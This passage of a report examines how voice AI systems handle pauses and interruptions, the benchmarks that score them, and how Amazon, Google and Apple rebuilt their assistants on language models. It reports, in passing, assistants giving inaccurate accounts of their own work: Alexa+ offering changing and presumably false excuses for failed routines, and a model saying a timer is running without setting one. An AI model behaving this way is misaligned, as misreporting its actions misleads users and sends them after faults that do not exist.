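| SSSD | 727 | Crowdsourced |
| Switchboard | 260 | Telephone |
| CASPER | 200 | Crowdsourced |
| TurnBench | 30 | Voice actors in a studio |

Together they contain about 8,000 hours, less speech than a ten-year-old has heard. Most recordings on the web are of little help because podcasts and films usually mix the voices into one track, and editors cut the pauses and interruptions that a model would need to learn from. Ordinary conversation is also private, so researchers have to recruit people and get their consent.

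Moshi's developers began with a text model and a large amount of unlabelled audio. According to *WavChat* (2024), they then used Fisher, a corpus of telephone conversations, to teach the model about overlaps and interruptions, and finished with dialogues between a user and the system. The speech recogniser Whisper was trained on about 350 times as many hours of audio as Fisher contains. OpenAI has not published how much two-channel conversation it used to train GPT-Live, and Thinking Machines Lab, which makes a competing model, has not disclosed its training data.

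Companies could collect far more data than researchers have. Over 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, and a voice call keeps the user's audio separate from the machine's. People may adapt their speech to the machine, as with Siri and Alexa, but probably less as the machines improve. The review site Yelp uses GPT-Live to answer restaurants' phones. Its technology chief says in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences, but he was endorsing a product and gave no figures. If he is right, each generation of voice systems may produce better training data for the next.

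Converting these calls to text would lose much of their value. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's interface still needs separate messages, so a server divides the overlapping speech into turns. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant may not get its own message.

### Tests of pauses, interruptions and backchannels

Full-Duplex-Bench is a common test of turn-taking. Its first version has 727 clips: 353 of people pausing mid-turn, 200 of interruptions, 119 of finished turns and 55 that call for backchannels. The main measure is how often the system takes the turn. It should do so after a finished turn or an interruption, but not during a pause.

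A system that talked at every opportunity would get perfect scores for finished turns and interruptions, so it is important to also test whether a system stays silent when the user pauses mid-turn. *D2* (2026) converts models that wait their turn into full-duplex ones. Its best-known version replied to 99.2% of finished turns after about half a second, and took the turn after 99.5% of interruptions. But it stayed silent at only 21.3% of pauses, which users would find pushy. BayLing-Duplex, another research model, stayed silent at 72.2% of pauses, but took an average of 5.6 seconds to reply to a finished turn, which users would find very slow.

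Companies report large improvements. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, and that interruptions of learners at Speak, a language-tutoring company, fell by almost 80% compared with turn-based systems. A later version of the benchmark adds background speech and remarks the user makes to someone else. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reports that Thinking Machines Lab's model scored 77.8 on that version and GPT-Realtime-2, in its fastest mode, scored 46.8. Both companies ran the tests themselves.

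Talking Turns, a 2025 benchmark, uses a model trained on human telephone calls to judge when a system should have spoken. It found that the systems it tested sometimes missed their turn, interrupted too aggressively and rarely used backchannels.

Bastani and Modarressi compared machines with what people had actually done. They took 176 casual conversations and selected moments where one person paused and the other stayed silent, and moments where one finished and the other replied. At 300 moments of each kind, a voice system took the listener's place. They also asked the systems about facts mentioned earlier in the conversation:

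| System | Stayed silent at pauses | Median delay after finished turns | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 0–2% | 0.5 s | 43–49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0–2% | 1.7 s | 38–42% |
| Grok Voice | 0–2% | 0.9 s | 46–70% |
| PersonaPlex (full duplex) | 22% | 1.1 s | 13–20% |
| Moshi (full duplex) | 39% | 0.09 s | 17–28% |

The first three waited for silence and then almost always spoke. Grok rarely talked during a pause, but only because it was so slow that the other person had usually resumed by the time it spoke. OpenAI also offers a detector that considers the user's words, and the researchers tried GPT Realtime with this detector on its most patient setting. The model seldom spoke during a pause, but in 88% of cases it spoke after the person had resumed, and its first words came a median of six seconds after the pause had ended.

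The delays are not directly comparable, because the researchers told the first three systems when a turn had finished, whereas the full-duplex models had to detect this themselves. Moshi's very short delay does not show good timing, because it was often already talking. The test also counts silence as the only correct response to a pause, although a listener might reasonably say "mm-hm". The version of GPT Realtime tested dates from August 2025, so the results do not cover GPT-Live.

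### The same questions in text and in speech

In December 2024 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave GPT-4o 1,000 reasoning questions. It answered 92% correctly in text, but a version that listened to the questions and spoke its answers got only 66%. Accuracy fell very little when one program transcribed each spoken question, the text model answered it, and another program read out the reply. The spoken questions therefore contained the information needed to answer them, and the model reasoned less well when it worked directly with sound.

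In Bastani and Modarressi's test, GPT Realtime, Gemini and Grok received most of the earlier conversation as text, while Moshi and PersonaPlex heard it. Moshi and PersonaPlex had poor recall, which also suggests that models remember less of a conversation when they hear it than when they receive it as text. But these two models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so hearing may explain only part of their poor recall.

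GPT-Live avoids much of this loss by having a text model do the difficult reasoning. The approach seems to work well for a flight search. It is less suited to the doctor's silence, where the evidence is in the timing and the voice model has to detect it before it can pass anything to the text model.

### A target to hit or a signal to interpret

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it announced that the model could respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, similar to a person's response time, and linked to the study by Stivers and colleagues. Federico Rossano, who co-wrote the study, wrote that he was honoured but that OpenAI had missed the point by treating the average gap as "a benchmark to hit" rather than "a signal to interpret".

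His criticism also applies to most of the benchmarks, which treat shorter delays as better. A machine in the doctor's place would get a top score for saying "Yes, it will" after a fifth of a second. Backchannel tests have a similar weakness. *Instruct-FD* (2026) notes that they usually compare a system's timing with one fixed human pattern, although a good listener says "mm-hm" more often to some people than to others. A single timing target also wouldn't suit speakers of both Japanese and Garrwa. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) tested full-duplex systems in English and Japanese and found that they behaved differently in the two languages.

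Newer models make some use of timing. GPT-Live waits while a user thinks and says "mhmm" to show that it is following. eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that Google's model can detect frustration in a user's voice, though from tone rather than timing. None of the benchmarks described here tests whether a model can infer from a delay what a person is reluctant to say. Researchers could easily test this by asking someone "Are you free to help me move on Saturday?", recording the answer "yes", and playing it to the model after a gap of either 0.2 or 2 seconds. A good listener would be more likely to ask "Are you sure?" after the slow "yes".

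There is also little evidence that models use delays to convey anything. A voice model could learn from recordings to hesitate before bad news, as Wallis wanted the Communicator system to do. At present, a machine's delay mostly reflects how long it takes to compute the answer. Gemini's median delay of 1.7 seconds is well within the range that people associate with bad news, even when the answer is yes. Users may learn to ignore such delays, but they would then ignore deliberate hesitations too.

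### Where the shortfall comes from

In systems that wait for silence, the fault is mainly in the design. When Bastani and Modarressi lengthened GPT Realtime's waiting period from 300 to 500 milliseconds, without changing the model or its training, the share of pauses in which it started talking fell from 26% to 17%. Training it on far more conversation would not have helped much, because the software requested a reply after every silence. The Echo had the same problem, but here it lies in a small component of a far more capable system.

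In a full-duplex model, training can change when the model speaks, so data matter more. Moshi learned about overlap from less than three months of continuous audio. It stayed silent during more pauses than any of the other systems, but still talked during most of them. More conversational data might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Context Spanning* (2026) describes a model that produced many more backchannels after training based on the CANDOR conversations. More of its responses also counted as taking the turn, so it had learned to speak more often without learning to leave the turn with the other speaker. Training on audio also takes far more computation than training on text.

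GPT-Live's improvement supports the broad scaling claim over the narrow one. OpenAI changed the design but has not said how much of the gain came from that and how much from better data or a larger model. To find out, researchers could train one full-duplex design on 200, 2,000 and 8,000 hours of two-channel conversation and test each version on the same pauses.

A simpler explanation for the failure to interpret silence may be that developers have been measuring speed. Recordings already contain hesitant answers and what followed them, and a full-duplex model receives the silence as part of its input. If such a model were rewarded in training for detecting hesitation and still accepted the slow "yes" about Saturday, that would be much better evidence of a limit than current benchmarks can provide.

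## Voice assistants rebuilt on language models

In 2025 and 2026 Amazon, Google and Apple rebuilt their pipeline assistants around language models. Many customers kept the same speaker and went on asking it for music and timers, so the change resembles a natural experiment. If a fixed list of intents kept the old Echo from conversing, an Echo with a language model should converse much better. The comparison is imperfect because the companies changed much more than the size of the model and most customers chose when to switch.

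### Three slow releases

Amazon showed its replacement first. In autumn 2023 Dave Limp, then head of its devices business, chatted on stage with a version of Alexa that ran on a language model, and it wrote a message to his friends about a football game. Amazon said customers would have it soon, but they were still waiting the following June, when Fortune (2024) looked into the delay. Amazon announced a rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025 and gave customers access gradually. A year later it opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. According to Amazon (2026), it is free for Prime members and costs others $19.99 a month. By July 2026 everyone in Canada could use it too, and Amazon (2025), an announcement since updated, listed early access in Brazil, Mexico and six European countries. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reported that early access reached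 Japan on 29 October.

Google announced Gemini for Home in autumn 2025 as the replacement for Google Assistant on its speakers and smart displays. The full launch was due in spring 2026, but the assistant was still in early access at the end of November. In *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, Schenck (2026) reports that Google will retire the old assistant from home devices on 2 August 2027, and customers can keep it until then.

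Apple promised a smarter Siri in 2024. Park's *Apple Unveils Smarter Siri and iOS 27 at WWDC 2026* (2026) reports that Apple unveiled it on 8 June 2026, along with a partnership that lets Siri use Google's Gemini models. Apple released it to the public in September as part of the iPhone's new operating system, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Pritchard's *Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026) says that the new Siri runs on five models built from Gemini and that Apple left the European Union out of the rollout.

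Amazon took almost two and a half years to go from a stage demonstration to a general release, although language models could already chat fluently in 2023. This suggests that conversation was not the hardest part to build, though cost or caution may also explain some of the delay.

### How a request becomes an action

A cook who wants a soft-boiled egg may not know how long to boil it. In its launch post, Google's *Gemini for Home*, the company says that a user can ask for a timer for an egg without giving a time, and Gemini will work it out. An assistant of this kind typically handles the request as follows:

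1. The speaker detects a wake word, such as "Alexa", and sends the sound that follows to a server. A speech recogniser turns it into text, unless the model can take sound directly.
2. Software adds the recent conversation, the names of the lights and other devices in the home, and a description of each available tool. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call on, such as a clock, a music service or a booking site.
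3. The model works out what the user wants and writes a call to one of the tools. For a soft egg, this might be `set_timer(seconds=360, label="egg")`.
4. Other software checks that the call has the right format and passes it to the clock.
5. The clock starts and reports success, or returns an error.
6. The model receives this report and writes a reply, such as "Six minutes for your egg", which a synthesised voice reads out.

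A longer job repeats steps 3 to 5. In Amazon's example, a customer needs an oven repaired, and Alexa+ finds a repairer through the website Thumbtack, logs in, arranges the visit, and tells the customer when it has finished. Amazon groups the tools and instructions for each type of task into what it calls "experts", which together connect to tens of thousands of services and devices.

Engineers still have to build every tool, just as they had to build every action in a pipeline assistant, but they no longer have to foresee how people will ask for it. When Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, told Alexa+ "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it adjusted both the lights and the heating (*How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, reprinted by Digitpatrox, 2025). Google gives the example of a request to turn off all the lights except those in the office. A pipeline assistant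 could handle either request only if a designer had planned for that combination.

### Why a timer became less reliable

After Tuohy switched to Alexa+, her coffee machine often failed to run its usual routine, and Alexa+ gave a different excuse almost every time. She reports similar trouble with lights, timers, music and weather reports.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech explained that the old assistants matched templates, which handle a request for a ten-minute timer the same way every time. A language model has to write a call that the clock will accept, and it can fail in several ways. It could enter 10 in a field that counts seconds, so the timer rings after ten seconds. It could also set a reminder instead of a timer, or reply "Ten minutes, starting now" without calling the clock.

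A language model also usually chooses its output partly at random. If it gives the correct call a probability of 97%, a request made daily will fail about once a month. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old assistant ran a coffee routine on 99.5% of mornings and the new one runs it on 97%. The old one would have an 86% chance of getting through 30 mornings without a failure, and the new one 40%. A drop that would hardly matter on a benchmark can therefore make a daily routine unreliable.

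Developers can make a model always choose its most probable output. The same command may still produce different results from one morning to the next, because the input includes the recent conversation and the state of the home as well as the command. The model also takes extra time because it has to write both the call and the reply.

Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, whose research also found the newer assistants less reliable, told Tuohy that they will never match the accuracy of the old technology on these commands. He thinks the question is whether their wider range of abilities is worth the loss of accuracy. But he compares the new assistants with a system that is "100 percent accurate", which the old ones were not. The old assistants used statistical speech recognition, and Tuohy says they worked if the user chose exactly the right words. The Kent family needed four attempts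 to open a quiz. Regular users had also stopped making requests that tended to fail, which made the old assistants seem more reliable than they were.

### What engineers did about it

A system can also use both technologies. If a request exactly matches a common command, software can send it straight to the clock, and the language model can handle everything else. Jain's "never" may be true of a language model on its own, but not necessarily of such a combination. The system still has to recognise which requests are simple. "Set a timer for ten minutes before the film starts" begins with the same words as "set a timer for ten minutes" but is more complicated.

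Google assigned ordinary requests to a tightly constrained version of Gemini and open conversation to a freer one, Gemini Live. Anish Kattukaran, who runs the product, told Tuohy that Google wants Gemini Live to do everything eventually. Amazon also uses several models. Tuohy found that dividing the work made the assistants inconsistent, because their abilities depend on which model is answering. According to Riedl, nobody has yet worked out how to train a language model to be precise or inventive as the situation requires.

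By November 2026 Google had made common commands faster for everyone in its early-access programme. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) also lists fixes for two faults. Gemini sometimes lost track of which lights it had just turned off when the user asked for them back on, and it sometimes replied that nothing was playing when the user asked it to stop the music. Google also began letting people set timers and control devices during a Gemini Live conversation, which partly removes the division Tuohy complained about.

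### Amazon's figures

Amazon has published the most about how people use a rebuilt assistant, but all its figures come from its own announcements. Nine months after the launch, Amazon reported tens of millions of customers, who had twice as many conversations as before, made three times as many purchases and asked for five times as many recipes. In October, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of millions" were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more.

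The October number may include people who don't talk to a speaker. Customers can type to Alexa+ on a website, and *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant alone had over 400 million users in a year. If "Alexa experiences" covers shopping, most of the people Amazon counted may never have spoken to Alexa+.

The increase in talking is also ambiguous. The customers who asked for early access were probably enthusiasts, and people also talk to Alexa more when they have to repeat a failed request, such as turning on the lights. Amazon says that some conversations continue over several days, but in these announcements it has not given an average conversation length or a success rate for timers.

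The recipe figure is harder to explain by failed requests alone, because people had little reason to repeat a recipe request five times. It suggests the old logs understated what people wanted. Amazon also says customers still rely on Alexa as they always did, so the new requests seem to have been added to the old ones.

### Reviewers and people who switched back

Reviewers mostly agree that the assistants became better at conversation. Fortune (2025) tried Alexa+ for several weeks and found its conversation "mostly very fluid" and vastly better than the original Alexa's. Siri's reviewers were also fairly positive. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was delighted after a month with a test version. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called Siri practical but plain.

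They disagree more about whether the assistants became more useful. Gizmodo's reviewer liked giving Gemini for Home several instructions at once, but found it slower than the old assistant and still prone to misunderstanding. The German technology writer Martin Thalberg, who used several Echo devices for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, switched Alexa+ off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he complains that Amazon made Alexa smarter, though he had never needed it to be profound, and spoiled the things that used to work.

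Opinions of Google's assistant became less negative during the autumn of 2026. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) reports that the switch to Gemini had drawn mostly complaints for a year, but quotes a Reddit user who expected it to be horrible and was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) describes the experience as "rocky at first" and much better after the November update, even on old speakers.

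None of this shows how many users are satisfied or how often the assistants fail. People who write about a product tend to love it or hate it. In a poll in Grush's article, about eight of 29 readers planned to switch to another company's system, but so small a group of readers who chose to vote cannot represent Google's customers. People may also leave for reasons unrelated to language. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) mentions privacy and advertising as well as faults in performance.

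Households that move to Gemini for Home cannot return to Google Assistant, so counting the people who switch back would miss even very unhappy Google customers. Amazon's customers are a better group to study because Thalberg was able to switch back from Alexa+, but Amazon has not said how many others did the same.

Complaints about speed would be easy to check. Researchers could place an old and a new assistant in identical rooms, play each the same 200 recorded commands ten times, and note whether each command worked and how long it took. Half the recordings should use the wording the old assistant expects, and half should be requests from people who have never owned one. The old assistant might well do better than the new one on the first half and worse on the second. Researchers have until 2 August 2027 to run this test on Google's devices.

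### Why people forgive ChatGPT more easily

Fortune's reviewer did not find Alexa+ better at conversation than ChatGPT's voice mode, but ChatGPT's users complain far less about controlling lights. People usually open ChatGPT to ask, plan or discuss something, so it seems natural for its replies to vary from day to day. The same variation in an assistant that controls a lamp makes the lamp seem broken.

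ChatGPT also did not replace an earlier voice product, so its developers had no ten-year-old user habits to disrupt. An Echo owner may have linked the assistant to a dozen devices, may speak to it while their hands are busy, and can easily notice when setting a timer takes two seconds longer. A ChatGPT user asking for advice about a difficult colleague has no earlier response time to compare it with.

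User counts are little help in judging the difference. OpenAI counts over 150 million people a week who speak to ChatGPT, but that includes people who only dictate messages. Amazon's count probably includes people who only type. Neither count shows how many people hold a spoken conversation of more than a few turns.

Google offers two ways to talk to Gemini on the same speaker. With the ordinary assistant, users have to say "Hey Google" before each request, even a follow-up, as in the example about a blocked dishwasher in Google's launch post. With Gemini Live, they can pause, interrupt and change the subject without repeating the wake word, much as in ChatGPT's voice mode. Gemini Live requires a subscription that starts at $10 a month, and three of Google's older devices cannot run it. Some customers may therefore judge Gemini's conversational ability by the ordinary assistant, which is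 harder to converse with.

### What still went wrong in December 2026

When Tuohy's coffee machine did nothing, the assistant had probably understood that she wanted coffee, because the request was simple and the assistant replied that it couldn't do it. The fault was more likely in the call to the machine or in the link between Amazon's software and the manufacturer's. Misunderstanding was a more likely cause when Gemini lost track of which lights the user meant, because working that out requires remembering the conversation so far.

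The table sorts the main complaints in this way. The causes are inferences from what users describe, since the companies rarely explain individual failures.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The user has to find the right command word | Understanding | Much less common |
| The assistant accepts only one simple instruction at a time | Understanding | Largely gone |
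| Follow-up requests fail | Understanding | Usually work, with occasional lapses |
| The assistant talks over a pause | Turn-taking | Google reduced it in July |
| Simple commands take too long | Speed | Google improved it in November |
| Timers, lights and routines fail unpredictably | Tool calls and device links | Improved, but still a source of complaints |
| A device stops working after the switch | Device links | Remains |
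| Every request needs a wake word | Product design | Remains outside modes such as Gemini Live |

*World Cup scores, better assistance hit Gemini in Google Home update* (Diaz, 2026) describes an update that improved Gemini's turn-taking, so that it cut people off less often. Google's own list of fixes is better evidence that the problem existed than a review would be, but weaker evidence that the problem is gone.

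Problems with devices have persisted through several updates, and a better grasp of English would not help with them. After Grush moved his home to Gemini, one cheap smart plug stopped working. His third-party speaker stayed on Google Assistant and began to say "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" more often. He warns that the switch can break special commands on Sonos speakers. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reports that other users criticised Google for adding voice features without repairing broken functions.

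The excuses Alexa+ gave Tuohy were a failure of conversation as well as engineering. Unlike the old assistants, Alexa+ explained its failures fluently, but the explanations kept changing, so most were presumably wrong. A blunt error message would at least not have sent her looking for a fault that did not exist. Giving the model an accurate error report in step 5 might help more than improving its command of language.

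Reviews also don't examine some older problems. Siri and Google Assistant once saved "huh?" as a reminder, and the same scripted test would show whether their successors repeat the question instead. A current language model could easily recognise a written "huh?", but the assistant might still fail if the speech recogniser discarded the short sound or the device had stopped listening.

### How much of the change was scale

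The replacement did not isolate the effect of scale. Amazon gave Alexa "an entirely new architecture", with models from its own Nova family and from Anthropic, and changed the tools and the range of tasks. Any of these changes could have increased use. A cleaner experiment would vary only the language model and keep the tools and smart speaker the same. Amazon could do this without telling customers which version they had.

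Years of recordings had not made the old Alexa good at conversation, but its conversation improved markedly once Amazon changed the design. This is further evidence against the narrow scaling claim for pipeline assistants, and it fits the broad claim, which allows for new designs and tools.

The new assistants were better at conversation but not at completing tasks. For some users they were worse at it, at least at first, even though they could interpret far more of what those users said. Some customers later bought assistants that behaved much like the model in the egg example at the start, which promised six minutes while no timer ran. Larger models and more training on tool use would probably reduce the mistakes in writing tool calls, but they would not get Grush's smart plug working again.
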